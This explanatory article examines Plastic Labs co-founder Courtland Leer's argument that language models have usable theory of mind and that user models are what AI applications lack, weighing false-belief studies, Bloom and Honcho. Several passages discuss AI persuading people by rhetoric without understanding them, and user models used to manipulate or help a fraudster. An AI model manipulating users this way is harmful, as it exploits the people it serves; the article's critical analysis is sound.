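# Courtland Leer's argument that AI applications need theory of mind

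## What does Courtland Leer claim about theory of mind in AI?

Courtland Leer is a co-founder of Plastic Labs, a start-up whose software gives AI applications a description of each user. Since 2023, he and his company have argued that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can already infer much of what a person believes, wants and feels, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In their view, applications fall short mainly because they do not use this ability to understand their users.

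The argument combines two claims:

- Language models have a theory of mind that is good enough to use.
- A model of the user's mind is the main thing that AI applications lack.

The claim about what applications lack could be false even if the claim about ability is true. A travel assistant built on a language model that reads people very well may still book badly for reasons that more insight into the traveller's mind wouldn't fix. It may have last week's prices or be unable to reach the airline's system, or travellers may prefer typing "aisle seat, nothing before nine" to having a program guess.

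The company Mechanize agrees with Leer that AI applications need theory of mind, but doubts that models are good at it. In June 2026 it blamed weak theory of mind for much of what models get wrong as software engineers, saying they can fix a specific bug but struggle to anticipate what users want. Backlist's *Poor theory of mind is one of the main things keeping models* (2026), an entry in a daily selection of posts from X, includes the remark.

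### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

*Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error* (Leer, Trost and Voruganti, 2023) defines theory of mind as "the ability to impute unobservable mental states to others". An observer has to infer a person's beliefs and wishes from what that person says, does and has had the chance to see. Developmental psychologists test this ability with stories in which a character believes something untrue, and researchers now give similar stories to language models.

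The company's collected blog, Plastic Labs (2026), includes one such story in a post from March 2024. Paxton hates socks and Anderson loves them. They step into a closet and see a box of socks on a shelf. After Anderson leaves, Paxton moves the socks to a trash can without Anderson noticing. Anderson still thinks the socks are in the box, although the reader knows they are in the trash. A false-belief test checks whether someone can keep what they know separate from what Anderson believes.

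Another story in the same post works as a control. Connor moves a raincoat from a bucket to a hook by the front door while Ryker watches, so Ryker knows about the hook. Always naming the original hiding place gives the wrong answer here, so one has to keep track of who saw what.

Gu (2024), in *Applying theory of mind*, distinguishes knowing another person's mental state from applying that knowledge. Someone who infers that Anderson thinks the socks are in the box can apply that inference by predicting that he will go back to the box, or by deciding to warn him. Leer's argument requires this applied theory of mind, because a tutor that can report, when asked, that a student is bored but then continues the same lesson doesn't help the student.

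Leer and colleagues leave open whether language models really "have" theory of mind. They expect that debate to continue, and they note that whatever models have learned about mental states comes from text, not first-hand experience. They do, however, call the capability's usefulness "undeniable". Separating the two questions is sensible, because a reader who doubts that machines have minds can still accept the claim about ability. But "undeniable" was too strong for October 2023. Whether an inference about a user improves an application has to be measured, and their own measurement was a single experiment on the company's tutor.

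### Where a model of the user would fit

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. A prompt is the text an application sends to the model, often including instructions the user never sees. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. In notes on a 2023 developers' conference, AI Engineer explains retrieval as searching saved information and putting the result into the prompt.

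A language model on its own keeps no memory of users between requests. A chat feels continuous because the application resends the earlier messages with each request. Plastic Labs' January 2024 post *The missing piece of the stack* compares language models to horoscope writers, who are good at general statements that feel personal. The application has to supply any more specific information about a user.

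Leer and colleagues proposed having the language model infer a user's beliefs, emotions, desires and intentions while the user chats, save the inferences as facts, and retrieve the relevant ones later. The result, which doesn't require the user to fill in a form, is a user model, a stored and changing account of one person's mind and circumstances. Plastic Labs calls it a representation. The usual view in 2023 was that the application should supply the user's email, documents and activity records. Leer and colleagues thought this inadequate because it treats people as the sum of what they have produced on purpose and leaves out the mental states that people pick up from one another in conversation.

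A short Plastic Labs note from December 2023 uses summarising as an everyday example. Language models score well on summarising tests, the company wrote, but the points one reader would take from a text differ a great deal from those an average internet user would take. A summary can be accurate and still leave out what a particular reader needs. A user model might fill that gap, though the reader could also fill it by saying what the summary is for.

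### Bloom

Plastic Labs began as a research group on education and new technology. In its first project, it studied whether distributed ledgers (the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies) could improve learning. ChatGPT led the group to change its plans. According to Plastic Labs, the founders thought people excited about AI tutoring were overlooking that a language model gives every student essentially the same teacher.

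Their answer was a tutor called Bloom. The version the company released as open-source software on 2 June 2023 helped people with reading and writing over the chat service Discord. A student supplied a passage and Bloom asked questions about it. Bloom made two separate requests to a language model for each reply. The first produced a "thought" about the student, including their state of mind, goals and grasp of the text. The second used that thought to generate the reply. Bloom turned a running summary of the thoughts into a ranked list of the student's academic needs, which changed with every message.

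Plastic Labs did all of this with prompts, without retraining the model. Its post *Open Sourcing Tutor GPT* credits two co-founders with teaching experience for the example dialogues that showed the model how to respond. The post also compares how Bloom and Khanmigo, another AI tutor, respond to a student who simply asks for the answer. Khanmigo's reply scolded the student and repeated the question, while Bloom's expressed sympathy, explained why the task was worth doing and tried another approach. Because the company chose this single exchange itself, it illustrates what the designers wanted but not how often Bloom achieved it.

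Ten days later, Plastic Labs made theory of mind central in a post titled "Theory-of-Mind Is All You Need". The post said that a tutor has to find out what the learner wants, but students often don't know what they should be doing. Asking them to explain everything at the start is tiresome, and a good human tutor works it out along the way. So the company changed its request for a "thought" to have the model predict the user's unobserved mental state and list the information that would improve the prediction. After every message, Bloom inserted this text into the instructions for its next reply. This is applied theory of mind in the sense above, since the inference shapes what the tutor does next.

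The company reported that Bloom became more pleasant to talk to, less restrictive, and better at judging when to ask a question and when to keep the conversation moving. Its staff also removed nearly all mention of "tutor" and "student" from the prompts because they thought these words pushed the model towards a stock idea of teaching. The post gives no measurements, so these are the designers' impressions of their own product. Their impressions carry some weight because they had presumably spent more time with Bloom than anyone else, but they had also just rebuilt it and may have been inclined to see improvement.

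### What the company learned, and what it sells

Bloom ran free of charge for nine months and had thousands of users. In a January 2024 retrospective post, Plastic Labs called it "remarkably effective" and credited its design, which imitated the theory of mind of expert tutors. The company also wrote that Bloom was limited because it "didn't know enough about each student". It could reason about the current conversation but had too little information about the student to draw on.

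Barabander and Gorman, the company's investors, write in *Investing in Plastic Labs* that Bloom's students were not learning effectively because the app did not understand who they were or how they learned. This is hard to reconcile with the description of Bloom as "remarkably effective". Perhaps Bloom engaged students in single sessions but helped them less over a term. Neither account includes test scores or a comparison group, so we can't tell. Plastic Labs also wrote that Bloom produced better learning outcomes once it could store and use facts about students, but the experiment it cited measured predictions of users' next messages, not what they learned.

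The founders came to believe that every ambitious specialised AI application would run into the same lack of knowledge about its users, and they said that other developers kept telling them so. Plastic Labs' *2023 Recap* calls social cognition in language models "under-explored and under-leveraged". A later note on the old Bloom posts lists three lessons: all AI agents will soon need to keep learning about their users, the problem is too hard for each developer to solve alone, and Plastic Labs was unusually well placed to solve it. The third is a business judgement, and the first two go well beyond tutoring. Tutoring is close to the best case for the argument, because so much of a teacher's work depends on what is going on in a pupil's head. Evidence from a tutor can't show that the same lack of knowledge about users holds back a legal assistant or a coding tool.

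The company suspended Bloom and turned to Honcho, which it first released on 18 January 2024. That release stored an application's data separately for each user but did little to infer what users were thinking. Plastic Labs presented it as an open-source version of a service that OpenAI already offered. By late March, the company had added user modelling and a way for applications to query Honcho about a user in ordinary English. For example, a travel assistant could ask how a user feels about early flights.

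Plastic Labs therefore sells the software that its argument recommends. Plastic Labs' *Working at Plastic* describes Honcho as using theory-of-mind inference to build its representations of users. Plastic Labs charges developers $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) stored in Honcho, and between 0.1 and 50 cents per question about a user, depending on how much reasoning the answer takes. Developers can also run the open-source version themselves. This financial interest is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell user models, particularly for the claim that applications lack theory of mind above all else, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the argument.

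### What Leer has said under his own name

Leer's company, Plastic Labs, attended a start-up programme run by the investor Betaworks in the summer of 2023. The programme's page, *AI Camp*, lists Leer as "educator & philosopher" and his co-founders, Vince Trost and Vineeth Voruganti, as a machine learning engineer and a systems engineer. The company's pitch already included using theory of mind to power agents that would act for one user and keep that user's secrets. Barabander and Gorman list Leer as chief operating officer, Trost as chief executive and Voruganti as chief technology officer.

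Most of the company's posts have no byline, so it's often impossible to tell which founder wrote a given sentence. The main exception is the October 2023 paper, which lists Leer as first author. He also posts on X, where he wrote in February 2024 that "llms are remarkable empaths" and that anyone who had read as much fiction would be one too. Leer also found the name Honcho, in Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End*, where a "Local Honcho" is an agent on the spot who coordinates an operation. The unsigned note about the name describes language models as "remarkable at theory of mind tasks, and thus at reasoning about user need". The "thus" assumes that skill at these tasks carries over to real users, but tracking what Anderson knows about some socks, in a story that supplies every relevant fact, is much easier than working out what a stranger needs from a few typed lines.

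According to Middle Tech's (2025) summary of a podcast interview with Leer, he sees AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, as a user experience problem because companies build these systems for the masses rather than for the particular person using them. The interview came a week after Plastic Labs announced $5.35 million in early funding.

Leer thus makes the claim about ability himself, in the paper and on X. When he writes under his own name about what applications lack, he is a little more careful than the company. In the paper, he and his co-authors write that a deep understanding of user psychology "will be critical", and that trustworthy AI agents require individual alignment, their term for fitting a system to one person's values and aims. The phrases "missing piece of the stack" and "key blocker" come from unsigned company posts. As a co-founder,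 Leer presumably agrees with them, but "critical" is a weaker claim than "the key blocker" because it allows for other things to be critical too.

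## Do language models have a theory of mind that applications can use?

Leer and colleagues relied on other people's research for the claim that language models have a theory of mind. Their main evidence came from Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist who gave false-belief stories to a series of language models. Kosinski wrote new tasks, 40 in the published version. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-4's training text probably included the older published tests, so a model might answer those from memory.

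Each of Kosinski's tasks had eight parts: a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight parts right. Someone choosing at random between two answers would do that at most once in 256 tries. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, from November 2022 and March 2023, solved 20% of the tasks, and older models solved none. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Leer and colleagues also used in their experiment, solved 75%, about as well as six-year-old children had done in earlier studies.

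Leer and colleagues also cite evidence that better prompts bring out more of the ability. Moghaddam and Honey (2023) used 16 short scenarios in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister borrows them and then puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes they are under the dress. GPT-4 answered nearly 80% of such questions correctly without help, and 100% when the prompt contained two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step, compared with 87% for people.

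The comparison with people favors GPT-4. The human participants had 18 seconds to read each scenario and answered on a new screen, while the model still had access to the text. Moghaddam and Honey also accepted some answers that gave the right reasoning as only one possibility. The improvement from prompting matters more to Leer's argument than this comparison does, because it required no retraining. Prompting raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 41 points, to 91%. Many of its earlier errors were replies that the story didn't give enough information, so part of the gain came from getting the model to commit to an answer.

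### Small changes that broke the models

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of Kosinski's stories and changed details that a child would notice. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of being the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

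Ullman then made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability. When the same story ended with Sam delighted at her find and the model had to complete "She loves eating", it favoured popcorn, at 58%. An accidental extra space in the text changed that answer to chocolate. GPT-3.5 even gave "chocolate" 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself.

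Ullman compares this to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 times 261. Its average score would be 99%, but the failure suggests it never learned to multiply. For the same reason, he thinks failures on simple variations should outweigh a high average on theory of mind tests.

That conclusion rests on only two stories. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 models on six sets of tasks, including alterations like Ullman's across 40 stories. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The models, including the March 2023 version of GPT-4, showed some ability but did worse on the altered stories. On a test of spotting social blunders, the best model did worse than always giving the most common answer.

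Shapira and colleagues also noticed that Kosinski's first version contained only false-belief stories, so a model could pass by always naming the wrong container. According to Ullman, Kosinski rated the best models as equal to nine-year-olds in that version. The published version added control stories that removed this shortcut, and GPT-3.5 scored only 20%. GPT-4's score of 75% is harder to dismiss because the test included those controls.

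Some of the failures may have little to do with theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often miss the common-sense point that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This explanation makes the models' theory of mind look better, but it wouldn't help Sam if an application misjudged what she knew.

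### Is the ability useful even if models don't "have" it?

Leer and colleagues cited both Ullman and Shapira but argued that the capability is useful whether or not models "have" theory of mind. This answers doubts about whether machines have minds, but Ullman objected that the ability is unreliable, which would make it less useful.

A calculator that fails on large numbers might serve a child learning times tables, but not an accountant, especially if its wrong answers looked just like its right ones. Users of a real application constantly create situations like the transparent bag, and no experimenter is present who knows the right answer.

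Ullman's rule that failures should outweigh averages is better suited to testing whether a model has learned a general method than to judging a product. A developer wants to know whether the application works better with the model's guesses about the user than without them, which depends on how often the guesses are wrong and how much harm the wrong ones do. A tutoring application that wrongly infers that a student is bored wastes a minute, whereas an assistant that misjudges what its user's business partner already knows could do real damage.

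Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, explain why it matters whether a language model's theory of mind is genuine. People seem to use a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and they can apply it to new situations. If a language model had a similar model, even if it differed from the human one, we could trust its judgements in unfamiliar cases.

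They tested this with two puzzles that have the same underlying structure. In one, a character who wants a fruit they like stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. In the other, the character is at a film festival where one screening starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o mostly predicted sensible choices in the fruit puzzle. A model that understood both puzzles should give matching answers, with a correlation near 1, but the correlation for GPT-4o's predicted actions was 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 when it inferred the character's beliefs and 0.18 when it inferred their desires, which is a concern for an application meant to work out what people want. GPT-4o also explained actions with mental states from which it would not have predicted those actions.

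Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave the same way, but they tested only this one, in November 2024. Their results are too old to show how current models behave, but the argument about unfamiliar cases still applies.

### Plastic Labs' answer to OpenToM

In February 2024, researchers released OpenToM, a set of stories whose characters have personalities, preferences and reasons for what they do. The researchers found that models did well on questions about the physical world, such as where an object is, but fell short on questions about the characters' psychology. Plastic Labs replied a month later with *Achieving SOTA on OpenToM with DSPy*. The company's staff suspected that poor prompts were holding the models back.

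They used DSPy, a software package that can try many sets of worked examples and keep the set that scores best. They spent about $300 applying it to GPT-3.5-turbo, a small and cheap model. The scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed answers and false ones. The selected examples raised GPT-3.5-turbo's scores on six of the seven question types and its average from 0.45 to 0.58.

The post opens with the claim that this method significantly outperformed every model tested, including GPT-4-turbo, at modelling mental states and psychology. The company's own table supports that for one of the seven question types. On questions about exactly where one character thinks another believes an object to be, GPT-3.5-turbo with examples scored 0.476 and GPT-4-turbo 0.187. GPT-4-turbo was ahead on the other six types, including questions about characters' attitudes, the most psychological in the set,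 where it scored 0.580 against 0.558. That gap is small enough to be chance, but a near tie doesn't support the claim either. GPT-4-turbo also had no learned examples, and the company, short of money for the experiment, didn't test whether they would have raised its score too.

Further down, Plastic Labs calls the findings "mixed but promising", which is fairer. Its staff could not tell why the chosen examples worked, and later research suggests that developers shouldn't rely on such examples. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave three small open models questions with answers from related OpenToM stories. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 42.5% to 56.4% and Qwen2.5-7B from 40.5% to 60.4%, but GPT-oss-20B fell from 35.6% to 28.9%.

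The company also objected to this style of test. It wrote that real products have memory and tools, can make several requests to a model, and deal with people instead of answering questions about hypothetical stories. This is a reasonable complaint, but Kosinski's tasks are hypothetical stories too, so anyone who rejects OpenToM on these grounds must also reject the main evidence in Leer's 2023 paper.

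### Stating a belief and acting on it

Gu and others built the *SimpleToM* dataset (2024) to test separately whether a model knows a person's mental state and whether it can apply that knowledge. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in the supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy. The test questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

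Most models were reliable on the first kind of question. But GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing between two answers. It scored 15.3% on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable, much worse than guessing, because it tended to blame characters like Mary for ignoring something they couldn't have known. When the researchers reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about what the character knew and had it reason step by step, it scored 93.5% on behaviour and 94.7% on judgement.

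Both sides can cite this result. Gu argues that a robust model should do well without such help, since an application can't have a person there to supply hints. Leer can reply that the application itself should supply them. His 2023 paper had already observed that models often disregard their own reasoning in theory of mind tasks when they do everything in one step. Its remedy was metacognitive prompting, Bloom's method of generating a "thought" first and using it in the next request. The *SimpleToM* reminder works in nearly the same way, so the result independently supports this design.

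But the reminder depends on asking the right question first. Gu's team knew that the mould mattered. An application would have to pick out the relevant fact from everything its user might or might not know.

Reminders also do less for small models. Saxena and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state in 99.4% of *SimpleToM* stories but predicted behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised this to 63.2%, and brief extra training on answered questions brought it to 69.7%. Worked examples also raised its behaviour score but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Examples from other stories raised GPT-oss-20B's judgement score from 3.1% to 42.2%, which is still worse than guessing.

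The same researchers tested whether models could follow a character's mental states as they changed over several scenes, which is close to what a user model has to do. Qwen2.5-7B did best, scoring 39.9% with help on questions with seven or eight possible answers. GPT-oss-20B stayed near chance whatever the researchers tried. A developer might choose small models like these to save money, but the results are weak evidence about how the largest models would perform.

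### Newer models

GPT-5 does much better. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) asked models to give others particular beliefs instead of reporting what others believe. A model might have to make one person believe that a colleague is in the break room when the colleague is somewhere else. It could only move objects and direct people between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, who had all passed two easy screening tasks.

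On the tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 also acted about as well as it answered questions about the same situations. This suggests the gap *SimpleToM* exposed in GPT-4o has narrowed a good deal. But GPT-5's results varied more than people's did when the researchers moved the same tasks to a different setting, such as from a hospital to a wedding reception. This is a milder form of the weakness Ullman found in 2023.

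Slater and colleagues cite earlier work led by their co-author Winnie Street as finding that tasks get harder for both models and people when they involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. In their own test, the older models did worse at creating such beliefs than at creating simple ones, while the newer models and the human participants each did about equally well at both.

Competitive games also test applied theory of mind, because a player gains by anticipating the opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different sophistication in a version of rock-paper-scissors and outperformed people. In a second game, where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 did about as well as people. The older GPT-4.1 did much worse, but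 it caught up when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

This seems to be more support for having a model write a thought about someone before it acts, but the benefit may not come entirely from better predictions. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Players who changed their moves more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making Gemini less repetitive. An application could likewise improve after a developer adds a "thought" about the user, even if the thought is inaccurate.

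Newer models still lose track of who knows what in group conversations. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun of FANToM, a 2023 benchmark in which people join and leave a chat. On its strictest measure, which requires every answer about a scenario to be right, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people scored 87.5. GPT-4 had scored 12.3 in 2023, so later models may well close the rest of the gap. In one failure, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins, and Claude Opus 4.8 assumed Nathaniel knew about it. A few of the benchmark's reference answers are debatable, which probably makes the models look slightly worse than they are.

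The test closest to Leer's concerns is MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get someone to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that people's success rate was 11% higher than that of OpenAI's o1-preview when the persuader had to discover what the other party knew and wanted. When the researchers supplied the other party's preferences, o1-preview did better than people.

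Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the later model o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. The other party was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. o3 excelled when it could see what the program knew and valued, but did no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. People did moderately well in both conditions.

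o3 persuaded human targets better than the human persuaders did, and the difference was clear when it was shown what the target knew and valued. The researchers attribute this to rhetoric that works without much insight into the listener. This is a reason to be cautious about Plastic Labs' early impressions of Bloom, since users may enjoy talking to a tutor that doesn't understand them especially well.

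The contrast between o3's two results partly supports Leer's case, because a user model would give the application the information that o3 used so well. However, in Leer's design a language model also has to gather that information, which o3 failed to do. Its task was harder than a real application's in some ways, because it had only one conversation with a program that volunteered nothing, whereas people reveal a lot about themselves over months of ordinary use. Only tests with real users can settle whether models can pick up enough from what people reveal.

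## Why would modelling the user be the missing capability, and how has the case changed?

Leer and his company needed a separate argument for their second claim, that a model of the user is the main thing AI applications lack. They began it in 2023 with a problem from economics and added most of the other steps in short posts between January and June 2024.

### 2023: delegating to an agent

When an owner hires an estate agent to sell a house, the agent may want a quick sale while the owner wants a high price, and each knows things the other doesn't. Economists call the failures that result principal-agent problems, where the principal is the person who hires the agent. Owners can reduce the risk by supervising the agent, but that takes time and slows the agent down.

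Leer and colleagues expected every service to become an AI agent and described Plastic Labs' mission as eliminating the principal-agent problem between people and AI. They warned that AI could make the problem worse, partly because AI agents may be faster and more intelligent than the people they work for. Their remedy was individual alignment. At its limit, an AI would understand a person so well that no meaningful difference remained between the two, and the person could delegate to it without any of their intentions being lost.

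A user model solves only part of this problem. It gives the agent more information about the seller, but house sellers mostly worry that they can't see what the agent is doing. It also doesn't change the agent's interests. An estate agent who learns that a seller is desperate to move could look harder for a fast buyer, or could talk the seller into a bad price. Likewise, knowing the user well makes an AI agent more helpful if its developer's interests match the user's, and more dangerous if they don't.

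Plastic Labs later gave individual alignment a political meaning, writing in its May 2025 launch announcement that people should decide how their own AI is aligned. It compared today's systems to a notebook whose manufacturer made it refuse to store memories. The comparison works for private writing, but a notebook can't send emails or move money. An AI agent perfectly aligned with a fraudster would help commit fraud, so individual alignment can't replace rules that protect other people.

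### Learning about users without asking them

In 2023, Leer went on to argue that applications should infer from conversation what a person believes and wants, because email and documents leave too much out. The company has since suggested feeding emails and notes into the same user model as chats, in a July 2026 guide on its newer Honcho blog (Plastic Labs, 2026).

An application could also ask users for the information it needs. Leer and colleagues point out that people differ in how well they understand their own psychology, which is a good reason not to rely on questions alone. But users can still answer many of the questions an application needs to ask. For example, a student may know when their homework is due even if they can't explain why they put it off.

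Inferring things silently also has a drawback. In the 2023 experiment, Leer and colleagues assumed that users didn't know the software was predicting them, and expected predictions to become harder once users found out. A developer who tells users about the modelling might therefore get a worse model of them.

### The hazards

Leer and colleagues list invasion of privacy, identity theft, manipulation and discrimination among the dangers of storing this kind of data. They also note that a breach of trust would hurt the organisation holding it as well as its users. They proposed several safeguards as future work:

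- **Encryption.** They call this a bare minimum. Users might hold the key themselves, or share it with the platform in two parts.
- **Confidential computing.** Special hardware would protect the data even while a program was working on it.
- **Access rules.** Each application would see only the data it needed, perhaps sorted by topic.

These measures mainly guard against theft and snooping. They do less to prevent manipulation and discrimination, which may come from an application the user has authorised. Access rules could stop a shopping app from learning about a user's bereavement, but a shop that is allowed to know what its customers love can also work out what they will overpay for.

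Leer and colleagues argued that it would be wasteful and risky for every application to build its own psychological model of the same person. The company's May 2025 announcement proposed a network through which applications would share one model that the user owned and controlled. There would be fewer copies to protect, but a single leak or careless permission would expose more. In January 2026 the company still described sharing between applications as something for the future.

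### 2024: what language models can infer

In January 2024, Plastic Labs said that others had overlooked user modelling because machine learning researchers concentrate on general tasks and the field has given more prestige to papers than to products. This may be true, but it doesn't show that user modelling is important, since people also neglect things that don't matter much.

The following month, Plastic Labs explained why language models should be good at understanding people. They learn to predict text, and in much of that text people work out what others think, feel and will do next. The company noted that people who read more tend to have better theory of mind and suggested that reading gives them practice. It also speculated that a model might need theory of mind to predict language well.

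The link between reading and theory of mind could run the other way, since people who are curious about minds may read more. Novels also describe what characters are thinking. A novelist can write "She was lost, but too embarrassed to say so", while a tutor would have to guess this from a student typing "ok, thanks".

On the same day, Plastic Labs argued for making broad inferences about a user's state of mind rather than predicting their exact words. Its staff had first tried to predict users' next messages, but found this very hard and not much use when it worked. The company wrote that even lifelong partners might manage it only a few times a week. A tutor that infers a student is lost can offer an easier example, but correctly predicting that the student will write "ok, thanks" would give it almost no idea what to do next.

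The company listed four advantages of broad inferences. They are likely to contain something useful even when partly wrong. They also include more claims, so the application can learn more from its mistakes and developers have more ways to check how well it models the user. The application can also act on those claims immediately.

The claim about checking is the weakest of these. The tutor sees only the student's next message, and "lost but embarrassed" is compatible with almost anything a student might type. Horoscopes are hard to refute for the same reason, and Plastic Labs had just compared language models to horoscope writers. Exact predictions may be of little use in a product, but they are easier to score, and Plastic Labs used users' messages for its measurements in both the 2023 experiment and a 2025 test where models picked a colleague's real next message from four options.

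### "Intellectual respect"

In late February 2024, the company complained that people had stopped exploring what language models could do. It looked back fondly on Sydney, the strange and sometimes unsettling persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, and called Google's Gemini "cringe". It said developers should show models "intellectual respect" by accepting that their abilities are impressive, giving them ways to explore those abilities and letting their output vary.

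This meant leaving more decisions to the model. A memory feature the company had released two weeks earlier let the model decide which facts about a user to save. The company reported that results improved the more it trusted the model, but it gave no measurements.

This advice makes sense when nobody can list in advance what matters about a user. But trusting a model doesn't help a developer notice the model's mistakes, and the unpredictability that made Sydney interesting would be unwelcome in an assistant with access to a bank account.

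### Is it the main gap?

In March 2024, the company said it was often asked why an AI application should be personalised at all. Its short answer was that people like it. They value bespoke products and friends who know them well, and recommendation algorithms keep them coming back to apps. The company argued that people have preferences even when they just want an answer from a purely transactional service, even a calculator, and that an application that ignores those preferences will lose to one that doesn't.

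People's liking for personal service shows that a user model can be useful. To show that it is the main gap, the company would have to compare it with other improvements, such as making fewer mistakes. For example, remembering how many decimal places someone likes makes a calculator slightly nicer to use, but the calculator is still useless if it gets every fiftieth sum wrong.

Plastic Labs comes closer to arguing for the stronger claim in its announcement of Honcho's private beta, where it wrote that the work people hand to AI applications "comes back mediocre at best". It blamed this on applications doing a task in a general way instead of the way the user would do it, and concluded that agents need user models before people will trust them to act alone. This explanation fits a wedding speech much better than a tax return, since people want a tax return to be correct and few care whether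 it sounds like them. Work can also be mediocre because the model is not good at the task, in which case a more capable model would help more than a better description of the user.

Longer context windows were another possible solution. If an application could give the model everything a user had ever written, it might not need a separate user model. In May 2024 the company gave two reasons why this wouldn't be enough:

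- The information has to come from somewhere, and most of it is still in the user's head.
- The model has to work out which parts matter at a given moment. In the company's words, "If everything is important, nothing is important."

The first reason still holds, although it supports asking users as much as inferring things about them. The second has weakened as models have improved. In December 2025, the company reported that a strong model with the whole history in its context window did almost as well as Honcho on one popular memory test. It also advised developers with only a few thousand tokens of history to put all of it in the window. Honcho's advantages were that it cost less and could handle histories too long to fit.

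In June 2024, Plastic Labs applied the argument to programming. The investor Chris Paik had predicted that AI would do to software what the internet did to journalism. The company agreed, but said that models still lacked the context to write code as a particular person would, including the answer to "What made you that person?" This seems too ambitious, since a new colleague can write good code without knowing anyone's life story, provided someone explains what the program is for and how the team likes to work. Mechanize's later complaint that models struggle to anticipate what users want is better evidence of a gap, but "users" presumably means the people who will use the software. An AI system wouldn't learn much about them from a model of the programmer.

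Plastic Labs has also become less opposed to asking questions. In May 2024 it called user surveys "laughably limited", but by December 2025 it preferred Honcho to ask for clarification when an answer was unclear. Modelling users and asking questions can work together, since a good user model might help an application choose which question to ask.

The same December post says that getting agents to model users correctly is "far more of a roadblock" to finished products than simple recall. This compares user modelling only with recall, not with reliability or general capability. The post also says that current models handle questions about time badly, which leads many users to underestimate them, but better insight into a user's mind wouldn't fix that weakness.

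### 2025: from users to any identity

The company had never wanted a single fixed profile of each user. In February 2024, it wrote that someone can be a completely different person when angry, at work or with old school friends, and that a user model should cover all of these versions. That June, it released YouSim, a text game in which players ask a language model to simulate anyone they can think of. Leer wrote on X that "the latent space contains all possible identities", roughly meaning that a language model can take on any character.

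The company says YouSim and the spread of AI agents on X showed that Honcho should not be limited to human psychology. In August 2025, it rebuilt the software around "peers", which can be people, AI agents, game characters or other programs. Honcho can model each one.

The company illustrated this with the board game Diplomacy. Alice tells everyone that she will be peaceful, then privately tells Bob that she plans to attack Charlie. If the developer switches on separate perspectives, Charlie's model of Alice contains only what Charlie has seen, so Honcho should answer yes when asked whether Charlie can trust Alice.

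This feature addresses the same problem that a false-belief test poses. The language model doesn't have to work out what Charlie knows, because Honcho leaves out the messages Charlie never saw. That avoids some of the mistakes even recent models make about group conversations, as long as people learn things only through messages Honcho has stored.

In September 2025 the company extended its idea of identity to organisations, brands and memes. The 2023 argument doesn't support this extension, because a meme has no beliefs to infer and no interests for an agent to serve. Developers may have good reasons to keep a changing record of such things, but those reasons aren't evidence that applications lack theory of mind.

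### Memory as reasoning

Most AI memory systems pick out facts, save them and search for them later. In its August 2025 post "Memory as Reasoning", Plastic Labs argued that this approach doesn't capture what it means to know someone. People form expectations about a friend and adjust them when the friend does something surprising. The company wrote that memory therefore depends on prediction, and that prediction depends on reasoning, which language models do well.

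The 2023 method copied the way people learn from surprise. It predicted a user's next message, compared the prediction with the real one and saved what it learned from the difference. The August 2025 post describes this kind of learning as the brain's way of coping with limited energy, information and computing power. The company argued that language models don't face the same limits, so developers should train them to apply formal logic to everything a user says. It claimed that this approach could exceed human ability. Logic would become the main way to build the user model, though surprise would still help to correct it.

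A companion post sorts conclusions about a person into four kinds, using the example of an office worker called Erin. She tells one colleague that she went for her usual run before church on Sunday, and that she started running about three years ago after her doctor mentioned her cholesterol. She tells another that she brought a salad for lunch and finished her book club's book on her morning run.

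| Kind of conclusion | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Something a person said | Erin is training for a half-marathon in October |
| Deductive | Something that must be true if the explicit conclusions are | Erin is a parent, since she mentioned her daughter |
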